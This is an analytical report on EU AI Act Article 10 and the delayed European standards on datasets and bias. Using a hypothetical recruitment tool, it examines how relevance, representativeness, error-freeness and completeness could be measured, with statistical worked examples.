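James Davenport of the University of Bath, who convened the working group responsible for both drafts, outlined their clauses as they stood on 25 June 2025 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025). His slides link only clause 6 of the dataset draft to a paragraph of the Act. The other links in the table are based on the subject of each clause.

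| Draft | Clause | Subject | Main part of Article 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 6 | Governance and planning | 10(2) |
| Datasets | 7 | Methods for raw data | 10(2)(b) and (c), 10(3) |
| Datasets | 8 | Methods for annotations, such as labels | 10(2)(c), 10(3) |
| Datasets | 9 | Release of a dataset | records for 10(2) |
| Datasets | 10 | Maintenance and retirement | 10(2)(c) |
| Datasets | 11 | Use of datasets in AI, especially for testing | 10(3) |
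| Bias | 6–7 | How bias appears, with examples | background to 10(2)(f) |
| Bias | 8 | Requirements for managing bias | 10(2)(f) and (g) |
| Bias | 9 | Assessing and measuring bias | 10(2)(f) |
| Bias | 10 | Reducing bias in data and annotations | 10(2)(g) |
| Bias | 11 | Reducing the impact of bias | 10(2)(g) |

The dataset draft separates raw data from annotations. This makes sense for the recruitment tool, where the applications are the raw data and the recruiters' decisions are the labels, because a complete and accurate set of applications can still have discriminatory labels. Both clauses also cover poisoning, in which someone deliberately tampers with data to corrupt the system.

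Clause 11 stresses the "semantic independence" of testing data, which presumably means that test examples must differ from training examples in substance and not just in form. If a candidate sent nearly the same application to two employers, and one copy went into the training data and the other into the testing data, the test would partly measure memorisation.

The outline has no clause heading specifically for representativeness or for the setting of use in Article 10(4). It shows only a few subclauses, so the committee may have covered both under the methods for raw data.

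Davenport listed the former Article 10(5), which permitted processing sensitive data for work on bias, as "not being standardised currently". It was a conditional permission, not a requirement, and the committee lacked both earlier work to build on and specific knowledge of the subject. He also asked how anyone could standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary". The omission conflicted with the request, which required coverage of everything in Article 10. The permission is now in Article 4a, which the request does not list, so the conflict has largely disappeared.

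In Davenport's outline, the dataset draft covers debiasing by cross-referring to the bias draft. CEN-CENELEC likewise explained in the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 that the dataset standard would refer to the bias standard as a way to conform to Article 10(2)(f) and (g). That document lists the dataset standard as the only primary standard for Article 10 and the bias standard as supporting. Since the request does not let one standard claim coverage through another, the dataset standard would need its own substantive requirements on bias, or the Commission would have to cite the bias standard too. Otherwise a provider could follow the dataset standard in full and gain no presumption of conformity on bias.

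### Why the drafts are late

The Commission dated its request 23 June 2025 and set a deadline of 31 August, less than ten weeks later. CEN and CENELEC had already reported significant delays in September 2024, under the earlier request. In November 2025, the working group "tentatively" expected working drafts of both data standards in December.

One reason was a lack of earlier work. *Standardised bias?*, an article in Internet Policy Review, gives two examples of existing European documents, a technical report on data governance and a technical specification on treating unwanted bias, and points out that neither was a standard. The specification came from an international text. JTC 21 could draw on both documents, but it had to write the requirements itself.

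The group also had too few people. In slides, Davenport asked for more input on dataset governance and marked the clause on measures of bias "help welcomed". ETUC repeated the call for contributions to the dataset draft in its December 2025 newsletter. At a meeting in Copenhagen that November, Commission representatives attributed the delays across the AI standards largely to a shortage of technical expertise.

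The Commission said at the same meeting that it would assess every requested standard before the standard went to public enquiry. Early checks can prevent a refusal after publication, but they can also lead to further revision. After reviewing the cybersecurity draft, the Commission asked for so many improvements that the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite.

### The measures to speed up drafting

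In autumn 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee their standards programmes, intervened. On 30 September they postponed new AI projects that had no direct link to the request. At a meeting on 14–16 October they adopted two further measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* presented as exceptional and temporary:

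- Small drafting groups of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, before the working groups received them for information and final comments.
- If a draft passed the vote at the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a second, formal vote.

The standards were meant to be available by the last quarter of 2026. The announcement does not name the six drafts, but the two on data were probably among them, because neither had reached a full working draft.

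According to ETUC, some experts in the working groups raised concerns, and JTC 21's chair took these into account in a plan for carrying out the measures. There are good grounds for concern, because a small group can settle the main choices before most experts see the text, and those choices are hard to reopen once experts are asked for final comments. For Article 10, they might include how to measure representativeness and whether to set any limit.

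Skipping the formal vote can leave objections unresolved when a standard is published, because CEN and CENELEC planned to deal with comments on a successful draft in the next version. Suppose the Portuguese standards body objected that a dataset draft allowed too few examples from small countries, but most other countries voted in favour. The objection would have to wait, while providers could already gain a presumption of conformity from the published text once the Commission cited it. Because prEN 18286 failed its enquiry, the committee had to work through the 1,288 comments before publication. If the draft had narrowly passed, CEN and CENELEC could have left them for the next version.

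CEN and CENELEC replied that the working groups would still see each draft and that the public enquiry would remain open to everyone. They also fairly pointed out that a standard published after the legal deadline comes too late for many providers. But the enquiry is a much weaker safeguard if a successful vote allows the committee to publish before answering comments.

### Where the drafts stood in December 2026

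In January 2026, experts reviewed both data drafts at a three-day workshop in Delft. They then aimed to send the drafts to the Commission by 15 June for its check before the enquiry. In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's public portal on quality and standards, Portail Qualité, still listed both as under development. The first part of another planned standard, on the trustworthiness of AI systems, had already reached its enquiry on 28 May, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

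The bias draft opened for public comment in October 2026, according to Napolitano, and was still under development in early December. The latest dated public listing of the dataset draft is Luxembourg's from July, so the draft's exact stage in December is uncertain. The Commission had not cited either draft.

The Commission cited EN 18286 almost nine months after its enquiry ended, which gives a rough idea of how long the rest may take. If the enquiry on the bias draft also lasts twelve weeks, it will close between late December 2026 and late January 2027. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the standard between mid-September and mid-October 2027, seven to eleven weeks before Article 10 starts to apply to recruitment tools on 2 December. The dataset draft would have to enter its enquiry by about mid-December 2026 to be cited by that date. Either draft could move faster if it passed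 at the first attempt and skipped the formal vote. A long dispute over thresholds could delay either one.

The standardisation request expires on 28 February 2027, so on this timetable the Commission would probably have to extend or replace it, as it did in 2025. The recruitment provider may have only weeks to collect the missing Portuguese applications and retrain its tool if it waits for the final texts. If it starts from a draft, it may collect data to meet a requirement that the committee later changes.

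## "Relevant" and "sufficiently representative"

Because there is no dataset standard yet, each provider has to work out for itself what "relevant" and "sufficiently representative" require. Relevance, the simpler of the two, is about whether an item of data belongs in the dataset, given the system's purpose. Representativeness is about how the dataset as a whole should relate to the target population, which statisticians have debated for more than a century.

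### Measuring relevance

An irrelevant item can be a whole record or a single feature (a recorded property, such as years of experience). The *Data quality management guidebook* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns against both. If the recruitment provider intends its tool only for permanent jobs, internship applications are irrelevant records. The file name of an applicant's CV is probably an irrelevant feature.

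ISO/IEC 5259-2, the international standard on data quality measures for machine learning, has a measure for each. Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, list the standard's measures and explain that most of them take the same form:

X = A / B

Each score is A divided by B, where B is the number of elements to which a requirement applies and A is the number that meet it. Feature relevance is the share of features that are relevant, and record relevance is the share of records that are relevant. If 30 of 40 features bear on an applicant's suitability, and 19,000 of 20,000 applications are for permanent jobs, feature relevance is 75% and record relevance is 95%.

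The division is easy, but someone first has to decide what counts as relevant. Jung and colleagues say software can compute both measures once an expert has set the parameters or the software has learned them from clean reference data. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has published a catalogue meant to turn relevance and other quality terms into concrete steps, according to heise online's *Data quality*.

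Learning from data which features are relevant is risky in recruitment. Hobbies may help to predict whom the recruiters shortlisted because some hobbies reveal an applicant's sex. A test based on prediction would keep hobbies, though few employers could defend them as a sign of ability. Conversely, an expert might delete sex as irrelevant to choosing applicants, and the provider could then no longer count the women in its data. Because checking a dataset requires information that selecting applicants does not, a usable requirement would have to state the task for which a feature is relevant.

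"Relevant" applies more naturally to the dataset as a whole than to every record, although its lack of a qualifier could suggest a threshold of 100%. One misfiled internship application hardly makes a set of 20,000 applications irrelevant. On this reading, the provider would be expected to remove the out-of-scope records it can identify, which most providers could do.

### The meanings of "representative"

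In four papers published in 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller identified six uses of "representative sample". *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) applies them to machine learning. Four describe the data: a miniature of the population, coverage of its variety, a sample that no selective force has distorted, and typical cases. The other two are praise without evidence and a placeholder for a sampling method that the writer specifies later.

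*On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934) distinguished stratified sampling, which draws units at random within groups, from purposive selection, in which the researcher chooses the units.

For Article 10, "sufficiently representative" also needs to mean that the data include enough cases from each group. A single case is enough to cover a group, but a learning system may need hundreds.

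| Meaning | What it requires of the recruitment data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same proportions | 45% women and 20% from Portugal | Gaps of 15 and 18 points |
| Coverage | Some applications from every group | Women and Portugal are both present |
| Enough cases | Enough applications per group to learn from and to test on | Depends on the precision required |
| Random sample | A known chance of selection for every applicant | The applications alone cannot show it |
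| Typical cases | Applications close to the average of their group | Possible, but unusual applicants drop out |

People who build datasets usually take "representative" to mean coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read the papers that introduced new datasets at two AI conferences in 2021. Of the 108 papers at NeurIPS, 66 used the coverage meaning and 15 the miniature. Of the 32 at ICCV, a computer vision conference, 27 used coverage and 10 the miniature. A paper could use more than one meaning. Ten of the NeurIPS papers claimed representativeness without justifying it.

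Specialists in certification may use "representative" in a different sense. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) defines a representative sample as one that contains key characteristics in proportions similar to the population's. A lawyer and an engineer could therefore agree that data must be representative but have different datasets in mind.

AISI combines the meanings in one list, which includes both over-sampling city dwellers in a national study and ignoring rare but critical conditions as failures of representativeness. But if a condition is rare enough, a provider can avoid the second failure only by over-sampling it.

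### What the formulas capture

A gap in percentage points is enough to compare the share of a single group. For features with many values, such as age, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest measuring the distance between whole distributions. One such measure, the Wasserstein distance, is how far one distribution would have to shift to become the other. If the applicants in the data had the same spread of ages as the target population but were all five years younger, the distance would be five years.

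For coverage, they suggest Shannon entropy:

C = −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the share of the data in group i. With two groups and logarithms to base 2, C runs from 0, when one group is absent, to 1, when both are the same size. The recruitment data score 0.14 when split into Portugal and everywhere else. Data that matched the target population would score 0.72, but data with 50% Portuguese applicants would score 1. A provider that maximised C would therefore overshoot the correct proportion of Portuguese applicants by 30 percentage points.

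ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a technical report from the European telecommunications standards body, has a cruder formula for coverage, which divides the number of categories present by the number required. ETSI applied it to a well-known dataset from the 1994 US census and got 100%, because all five racial categories appear. One record in each category would have given the same score. Only 10,771 of the dataset's 32,561 records (33%) are of women.

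ETSI also has a measure called representation bias, which it introduces by asking whether particular races or genders are under- or over-represented. The formula compares the shares of women and men who have a high income, so it does not measure how well either group is represented. Deleting nine-tenths of the women at random would barely change the score.

A dataset can also match each proportion separately and still lack a whole group. Suppose 45% of the applications came from women outside Portugal, 20% from Portuguese men and 35% from other men. The shares for sex and country would both match, but the dataset would include no Portuguese women. Jung and colleagues produced a similar effect in a table of 1,000 hospital records by replacing half the values in most text columns with others from the same column. The score for the distribution of values fell by only 0.14, while a score for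 the relationships between columns fell by 0.89.

ISO/IEC 5259-2 has a "representativeness ratio", but Jung and colleagues put it among the measures that software cannot compute, because it needs an expert's judgement. The standard also has a measure, listed under consistency instead of representativeness, that compares a column's distribution with a reference distribution. Software can compute this measure once someone supplies the reference.

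The limit for such a score would need to account for sample size. When Jung and colleagues compared random fifths of their hospital table with the remaining records, the distribution score averaged 0.88 before they had damaged any data. Small random samples differ from their source by chance, so these would on average have failed a limit of 0.9. The recruitment data have the opposite problem because the sample is large. In 20,000 random applications, chance would move the share of women by only about 0.7 percentage points either way, so a test for statistical significance would flag a harmless gap of one point.

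ISO/IEC's *Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), the final draft of the standard, has separate clauses on relevance, representativeness, balance, diversity and similarity. It defines the target population as the one "to which inferences are to be made". The organisation chooses the characteristics and measures for its own requirements, and the acceptance criteria may be quantitative or qualitative. The European edition, ISO/IEC's *Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2025), adopted the international text unchanged in May 2025, but the Commission has not cited it under the Act.

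StandICT.eu's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI* reproduces the public scope of the planned harmonised standard, prEN 18284. The scope gives no formula for relevance or representativeness, though the standard itself may go further.

Another candidate is the R-indicator, which is used in official statistics. Shlomo (2025) explains in *R-indicators for Assessing Representativeness for Survey and Non-survey Data* that it came out of an EU-funded project on survey quality. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, has tested it on administrative records, using the 2021 census for comparison. The usual formula is R = 1 − 2S, where S is the standard deviation of people's chances of entering the data. If everyone has the same chance, R is 1.

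R would mislead an assessor of the recruitment data. If the target population has a million members, a woman's chance of being in the data is 1.3% and a man's is 2.5%. Because both chances are so small, S is tiny and R comes to 0.99, even though men were almost twice as likely to be in the data. Dividing S by the average chance gives 0.30, which shows the imbalance better. A committee that borrowed the formula from surveys, where much larger shares of people respond, would have to adapt it.

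### How many cases are enough

For testing data, a provider can calculate how many cases it needs. If a system makes errors on a proportion p of n randomly chosen cases, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose the true error rate is 10% and, as in the full dataset, 30% of the Portuguese applicants are women. The table shows the margins if the provider keeps all 400 Portuguese applications for testing or only a fifth of them.

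| Group | All 400 for testing | Margin | A fifth for testing | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese applicants | 400 | 2.9 points | 80 | 6.6 points |
| Portuguese women | 120 | 5.4 points | 24 | 12.0 points |
| Portuguese women in one of six equal age bands | 20 | 13.1 points | 4 | 29.4 points |

The formula is unreliable in the last row, where the margin is larger than the error rate. An exact calculation for two errors among 20 women gives a range of about 1% to 32%, so the tool could be excellent or very poor. Dividing each age band among ten occupations would leave two women in each group.

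Keeping all 400 applications for testing also leaves none for training. The number needed for training depends on the model, the difficulty of the task and how much the tool can learn about Portuguese applicants from other applicants, and there is no comparably simple formula for it.

The margins also assume that the applications are independent. Suppose four Portuguese employers supplied 100 each, and applications to the same employer have a correlation of 0.05. Survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation. Here the divisor is 5.95, so the 400 applications give about as much information as 67 independent ones, and the margin grows from 2.9 to 7.2 points. A provider would therefore have to record which employer supplied each application.

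Copying records corrects the proportions without adding information. If the provider keeps 12 copies of every Portuguese application, it has 4,800 of them in a dataset of 24,400, or 19.7%, almost exactly the target. Someone who put 4,800 into the formula would report a margin of 0.8 points, but the provider would still have data on only 400 people. Copying can be a useful way to give Portugal more weight in training, but it is harmful if the same application ends up in both the training and the testing data. A requirement on proportions should therefore count distinct people, or come with a limit on near-duplicates, which AISI covers under similarity.

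Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found synthetic records in 18 of the 108 NeurIPS papers. A generator can produce 4,000 different Portuguese applications, but if it has learned about Portugal only from the original 400, it can't provide information about the applicants missing from those 400.

Wrong proportions in a test set are easier to correct than small numbers. Suppose the tool makes errors on 10% of Portuguese applicants and 4% of the others, and Portuguese applicants make up 2% of the test set but 20% of the target population. The overall error rate in the test set is 4.1%. Weighting the two error rates by each group's share of the target population gives the correct figure of 5.2%. Survey statisticians routinely weight results this way, though weighting can't replace people a survey failed to reach. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe a US health survey that deliberately over-sampled Black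 and Hispanic people and young adults, then weighted the results to match the civilian population.

### Three hard cases

There is no census of job applicants. A recruitment provider can look up how many women live in Portugal, but not how many will apply through its customers' websites next year. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* concludes that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. However, according to *Data Quality Assessment* (2024), summary statistics about the population are often enough for a comparison. The provider could use a survey of applicants, state its margin of error and explain who is missing from it.

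Checking for coverage and enough cases depends less on such figures. To check that it has 400 applications from Portugal, the provider needs a list of countries but doesn't need to know each country's share of future applicants. This is useful for new kinds of system, because nobody has had a chance to count their users.

A test before the first sale also cannot show that the data will stay representative, because the population may change after release. If a large Portuguese employer buys the tool and Portugal's share of applicants rises from 20% to 40%, the gap in proportions grows from 18 to 38 points, although the data are the same. At the error rates above, overall errors rise from 5.2% to 6.4%. The provider can calculate this without new data because the error rate for each group still holds. The rate for Portuguese applicants no longer holds if the applicants themselves change, for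 instance by starting to write their applications with chatbots. A standard could require providers to date their target population and repeat the comparison when monitoring shows a shift.

The third difficulty arises when discrimination has shaped the past population. Women might make up only 30% of past applicants because employers had a reputation for rejecting them. The data would then accurately reflect an unfair process. Article 10(3) weighs against reproducing that share, because the comparison is with the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The provider can set its target at the 45% it expects, though it might also ask whether more women would apply to employers who treated them fairly, which it can't determine from statistics about past applicants.

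Correcting the proportions does not change the recruiters' decisions. If women made up 45% of the data and recruiters had still shortlisted 20% of them, the tool could learn the same preference for men, even though the dataset passed every test of proportions.

*Sample representation in the social sciences* argues that a representative sample is one balanced on all relevant features. This helps explain why representativeness is hard to standardise. Someone has to decide which features are relevant before anyone can check the balance, and past discrimination may be relevant even if no column in the data records it.

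### What the setting of use adds

Article 10 does not define the four kinds of setting in paragraph 4, but each can point to something that a count of applicants would miss:

- Geographical: Portuguese universities grade on a scale from 0 to 20, while in Germany 1.0 is the best mark.
- Contextual: an application for a seasonal hotel job contains different evidence from one for a hospital post.
- Behavioural: applicants may write differently when they know that software will read their CVs.
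- Functional: a tool that ranks applicants for a recruiter needs different evidence from one that rejects them automatically.

The provider could meet the proportions for Portugal and still fail here. Suppose it bought 4,500 more Portuguese applications, enough to reach 20%, but all were in English and addressed to multinational companies in Lisbon. The tool would learn little about how people apply to a family firm in Braga. Conversely, it might learn the country's grades and job titles from a few hundred varied applications from Portuguese firms, even if Portugal's share stayed far below 20%.

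A committee could make paragraph 4 testable by requiring the provider to list how each setting differs from the source of the data and to show test results for each difference that could affect the output. An assessor could check whether every listed difference has a result. Checking whether the list is complete would be harder, and someone who has recruited in Portugal would probably do it better than a statistician.

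### Does composition predict performance?

A limit on proportions would be easy to defend if a group's share of the training data determined how well a system worked for that group. In the best-known experiment on this, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained three types of neural network to recognise diseases in two large public collections of chest X-rays (*Gender Imbalance in Medical Imaging Datasets Produces Biased Classifiers for Computer-aided Diagnosis*, 2020). They varied the share of women in the training data from 0 to 100%, in steps of 25 percentage points, and tested the networks on women and men separately.

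Networks trained on one sex did consistently worse on the other. Even when a quarter of the training images came from the minority sex, average performance for that sex was significantly lower than after balanced training. This is good evidence that composition can matter. But moving from 25% to 50% women also doubles the number of women, so such an experiment cannot separate the effect of their share from the effect of their number.

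*Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray Diagnosis?* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) again varied the share of women in the same two collections, but changed the sampling because some patients appear in many images. Imbalance did not explain the whole performance gap between the sexes, and the gap differed greatly between the two collections. A provider that only balanced its data could therefore still have a system that worked worse for women.

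In experiments from October 2026, Jung and colleagues linked data quality scores to performance more generally. They trained a model on clean data and tested it on increasingly damaged data, and its performance fell along with the scores. They damaged values but did not change the mix of groups, so the result supports measures of error more than measures of representativeness.

On this evidence, a large gap in proportions is a reason to test a group separately, but a poor substitute for the test. The link between proportions and performance may be weaker or stronger for recruitment than for X-rays. Portuguese applications may be similar enough to Spanish ones for the tool to learn from both, or they may differ in the details that matter.

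### Which meaning fits the law

Proportions are easy to test once a reference population exists. Coverage is even easier to test, but a single application satisfies it. An assessor can verify random sampling only from records of how the provider collected the data, and few providers that reuse old applications will have drawn them at random. Typical cases are testable too, but a dataset of average applicants would fail people with unusual careers, which the legislators almost certainly did not want.

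Article 10(3) requires data to be "sufficiently" representative and singles out the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Paragraph 4 adds particular settings. Together these suggest that the data should be good enough for the system to work for each group and setting, which is closest to coverage with enough cases. A dataset with exactly the same proportions as the target population could fail that aim, because a group with a share of 0.1% would have only 20 of 20,000 applications. There is still a case for proportions. They are the ordinary dictionary meaning of a representative sample, and a provider needs them, or weights based on them, to state one error rate for the whole target population.

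A standard could turn this reading into a requirement that the testing data contain enough independent records from every named group to keep the 95% margin of error at or below 3 percentage points, assuming an error rate of 10%. That takes about 385 records per group. The recruitment provider would need 265 more applications from Portuguese women, plus others for training, whereas matching Portugal's 20% share would take 4,500 more Portuguese applications. The requirement would be testable and, for groups of this size, probably achievable. It would ensure that the provider knows how often the tool fails Portuguese women, but a separate requirement would have to set the maximum acceptable error rate.

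The choice of groups would matter as much as the 3 points. If the standard named sex and country but not their combination, the provider could put its 400 Portuguese applications into the testing data and pass, even though only 120 of them came from women.

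## "Free of errors" and "complete"

The European Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, required datasets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". On a literal reading, a single mistyped date among 20,000 job applications would have broken the law. The phrase "to the best extent possible", added later, now softens the requirements to be "free of errors" and "complete".

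### How the wording changed

The proposal also put breaches of Article 10, like prohibited uses of AI, in the highest band of fines, up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover. DOT Europe (2021), an association of internet companies, asked legislators to avoid "impractical provisions on training datasets".

Academics objected too. In *Challenges of Enforcing Regulations in Artificial Intelligence Act*, Liza quotes Fiazza's remark that "it is not presently known how to fulfill the bill". Fiazza's example was medical robotics, where a dataset would have to account for rare events, unusual anatomy and rare diseases. Liza also cites Ebers and colleagues, who thought the rules were impossible to enforce and feared they would hamper innovation.

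Liza's own argument is more theoretical. Nobody can calculate in advance exactly how much data a deep learning system needs, so nobody can establish that a dataset is complete. It is also unclear what counts as an error when a system learns from unlabelled text or images. The second point is stronger, because the first treats "complete" as meaning "large enough". Specialists in data quality usually mean that nothing expected is missing, which is easier to check. Article 10(2)(e) also deals with quantity separately, which favours the specialists' narrower meaning.

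The first version was also impractical. If each application has 40 entries, the recruitment provider has 800,000 values to check. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and would make mistakes.

The Council, which represents the member states, added "to the best extent possible" in December 2022. Baker Botts' *Preparing for the EU AI Act* quotes the European Parliament's preferred draft wording, which called for data "appropriately vetted for errors" and as complete as possible. Under that wording, a provider that had checked its data carefully could have complied regardless of what it found. The final Act follows the Council and still requires the data itself to be free of errors and complete to the best extent possible. A recital adds that the datasets include their labels.

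The qualifier makes enforcement fairer but harder. Under the 2021 wording, an authority needed to find only one error. Almost every large dataset contains errors, so the authority could have fined nearly any provider it chose. Now it must also consider whether the provider could have done better, and the provider holds most of the evidence. The maximum fine also fell, to €15 million or 3% of turnover for most companies.

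A provider should not escape the requirement by never looking for errors, because the test depends on what was possible, not on what the provider knew. But an authority may find it easier in practice to act against a provider that logged 600 errors and left them uncorrected than against one that logged none. A standard could reduce the advantage of not looking by requiring every provider to search for errors and record how many it found, how many it corrected and why it left the rest.

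### Six kinds of fault

"Errors" and gaps cover several different faults:

| Fault | Example in the recruitment data | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 5 years of experience entered as 15 | The applicant's CV, or the former employer if the CV is false |
| Wrong label | A shortlisted applicant marked as rejected | The recruiter's original decision |
| Duplicate | One application that arrived through two job boards | A way to tell applicants apart |
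| Inconsistent records | An applicant with a degree in one record and none in another for the same date | A rule about which entries cannot both be true |
| Missing value | A blank under years of experience | Knowledge of whether there should be an entry |
| Missing variable | No column for the type of post | Knowledge of recruitment |

A missing variable may be the most serious of these and is the hardest to count. If the table has no column for the type of post, the provider cannot find out whether the type of post explains the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates, even if every cell is full and correct.

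### The measures in the ISO standards

Three international standards build on one another here. ISO/IEC 25012, from 2008, defines the qualities. Accuracy means that data correctly represent the true value, completeness that they have values for everything expected, and consistency that they are free from contradiction. ISO/IEC 25024 adds formulas, and ISO/IEC 5259-2 adapts them to machine learning, including labels. Most have the form already used for relevance, X = A / B:

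| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic accuracy | Values in a permitted form | Values checked |
| Semantic accuracy | Values that are correct in meaning | Values checked |
| Label accuracy | Correct labels | Labels checked |
| Value completeness | Values present | Values expected |
| Feature completeness | Values present in one column | Values expected in that column |
| Label completeness | Records with all their labels | Records that need labels |
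| Semantic consistency | Values that obey the rules | Values to which the rules apply |

Syntactic accuracy is easy to measure because software can check, for example, whether a date is possible. Semantic accuracy usually requires a comparison with something outside the dataset. ETSI did not distinguish between the two when it scored NASA's simulated jet engine data. It gave the data 100% for accuracy because the readings fell within the expected range, but a wrong reading within that range would also have passed. For the 1994 census data, ETSI acknowledged that checking a person's real income would require a source such as tax records, which public datasets rarely include.

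A dataset's measured completeness depends on what the provider counts. Suppose 16,000 of the 800,000 values in the recruitment data are missing, so value completeness is 98%. The gaps could be one blank in each of 16,000 applications, or every value in all 400 Portuguese applications (400 × 40 = 16,000). Reporting completeness for each column and each group would reveal the difference.

The census data has the same problem on a smaller scale. ETSI found 4,262 missing values and a completeness of 99.1%, yet 1,843 people had no recorded occupation, so at least 5.7% of the records were incomplete. The dataset marks gaps with a question mark, so a program that checked only for empty cells would have reported 100%. A blank can also be correct, for instance under "previous employer" for a school leaver. ISO/IEC's *Data quality measures* (2024) defines an empty item as one with no value, but notes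 that in some applications empty text is not a gap. Someone who knows the data therefore has to specify which blanks count as missing.

Consistency scores depend on the choice of rules. ETSI tested the census data with two rules, one of which was that a person who had never married could not be a husband or wife. It found no violations and awarded 100%. A provider with two easy rules can thus outscore one with 200 demanding rules, so a standard that set a threshold for consistency would also have to set requirements for the rules.

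Software can help find some faults. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Data Quality Evaluation Tool* checks image collections for duplicates, overlaps and faulty annotations, then converts the findings into ISO measures. These measures do not determine how many faults are too many. ISO/IEC's *Measurement of data quality* (2015) sets no ranges for good or bad scores, because these depend on the system and its users. AISI also leaves the limits open, asking for error rates "within acceptable thresholds" and "minimal" missing values.

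Combining everything into one number would not help either. ETSI defines an integrity score as the average of completeness, accuracy and consistency. A dataset that is 100% complete, 70% accurate and 100% consistent scores 90%, although three in ten of its recorded values are wrong.

### Checking a sample

A provider can inspect a sample of records instead of checking every one, as factories have long done with their products. It draws records at random, compares each with its source, and accepts or rejects the whole dataset based on the result.

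Suppose the provider wants to show that fewer than 1% of its applications contain an error. If exactly 1% did, a random application would be clean with probability 0.99, and 299 in a row would be clean with probability:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

If the error rate were 1% or more, a sample of 299 applications would therefore contain no errors less than 5% of the time. This is what 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% means. For other limits, the sample size is roughly 3 divided by the limit, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 applications.

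This requirement can be tested with fairly little work, but it is stricter than it looks. A dataset with an error rate of 0.5%, well within the limit, would produce an error-free sample only 22% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, the provider would need an error rate of about 0.017%, or three or four faulty applications among 20,000. Allowing one error in the sample would make the test easier to pass, but would require 473 applications to support the same conclusion.

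The details of the test could change the result:

- **The unit.** If 1% of values are wrong and the mistakes are independent, about a third of the applications contain at least one, because each has 40 values.
- **Repeated attempts.** A dataset with a 1% error rate passes about one time in twenty. A provider that drew 14 separate samples would have roughly an even chance that at least one was clean, so it should have to report every sample.
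- **Small groups.** A random sample of 299 would include about six Portuguese applications. If a quarter of all Portuguese applications were wrong and the rest of the data were perfect, the overall error rate would still be only 0.5%. To show that the Portuguese rate was below 1%, the provider would have to check 211 of the 400.

ISO/IEC 25024 explicitly excludes the statistical significance of random samples, so a committee would need to take sampling rules from elsewhere or write its own. Chinese rules for generative AI already set sample sizes and pass rates. A provider that builds on another company's language model may be unable to sample the original training data because it has never seen them.

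### When there is no true value

Sampling inspection works only if the checker can recognise an error. A checker can compare a recorded date of birth with the person's actual one. They can also catch some errors in a hiring label, such as a clerk entering "rejected" for someone the recruiter shortlisted. But they can't check whether the recruiter should have shortlisted that person, because no record of that exists.

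Even labels that seem factual may need an agreed tolerance. In an ETSI example about self-driving cars, annotators draw boxes around objects, and each box must overlap an expert's box by at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. One annotator correctly identified a pedestrian but scored 0.88, so the label counted as an error. With a limit of 0.85, it would have counted as correct.

For judgements such as shortlisting, researchers often measure agreement instead. Suppose two recruiters independently assess the same 100 applications. Each shortlists 34, and they agree on 80:

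| | Second recruiter shortlists | Second recruiter rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First recruiter shortlists | 24 | 10 |
| First recruiter rejects | 10 | 56 |

Some of this agreement would arise by chance. Two people who each shortlisted 34% at random would both say yes in 0.34 × 0.34 of cases and both say no in 0.66 × 0.66, or 55% altogether. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

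Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

This kappa means that the recruiters apply partly similar criteria, but the labels still depend a good deal on who made the decision. The second recruiter would have rejected 10 of the 34 applicants the first one shortlisted. A tool trained on the first recruiter's decisions would learn some of their habits. Kappa does not indicate which recruiter was right, and two recruiters who shared a prejudice against women could agree perfectly.

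A fixed limit on kappa would also be awkward. Landis and Koch proposed a popular scale in 1977 on which 0.55 is "moderate" agreement, but they admitted that its divisions were arbitrary. Kappa also changes with the shortlisting rate. If the two recruiters agreed on 80% of applicants, kappa would be 0.6 when each shortlisted half of them, but about −0.11 when each shortlisted only 10%, because they would then have no shortlisted applicants in common. With just 100 applications, the 95% range around 0.55 runs from about 0.38 to 0.73, so the provider could not tell whether it met a limit of 0.6.

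Most past applications have only one decision each, so to measure agreement, the provider would have to pay recruiters to judge a sample again without seeing the first result. Some disagreement might be legitimate, for example if the recruiters were filling different posts. CEN/CENELEC's *Data quality process framework* (2024), the draft European adoption of ISO/IEC 5259-4, gives guidance on labelling, but it covers how organisations run the process. A standard could realistically require providers to report agreement with its margin of error and explain how they resolved disagreements.

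### Error rates in real datasets

Even well-known datasets contain many errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined the test sets of ten popular image, text and audio datasets. An algorithm flagged labels that looked doubtful given a trained model's predictions, and paid online workers reviewed them. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a famous image dataset. The true rates could be higher, since the algorithm may have missed errors.

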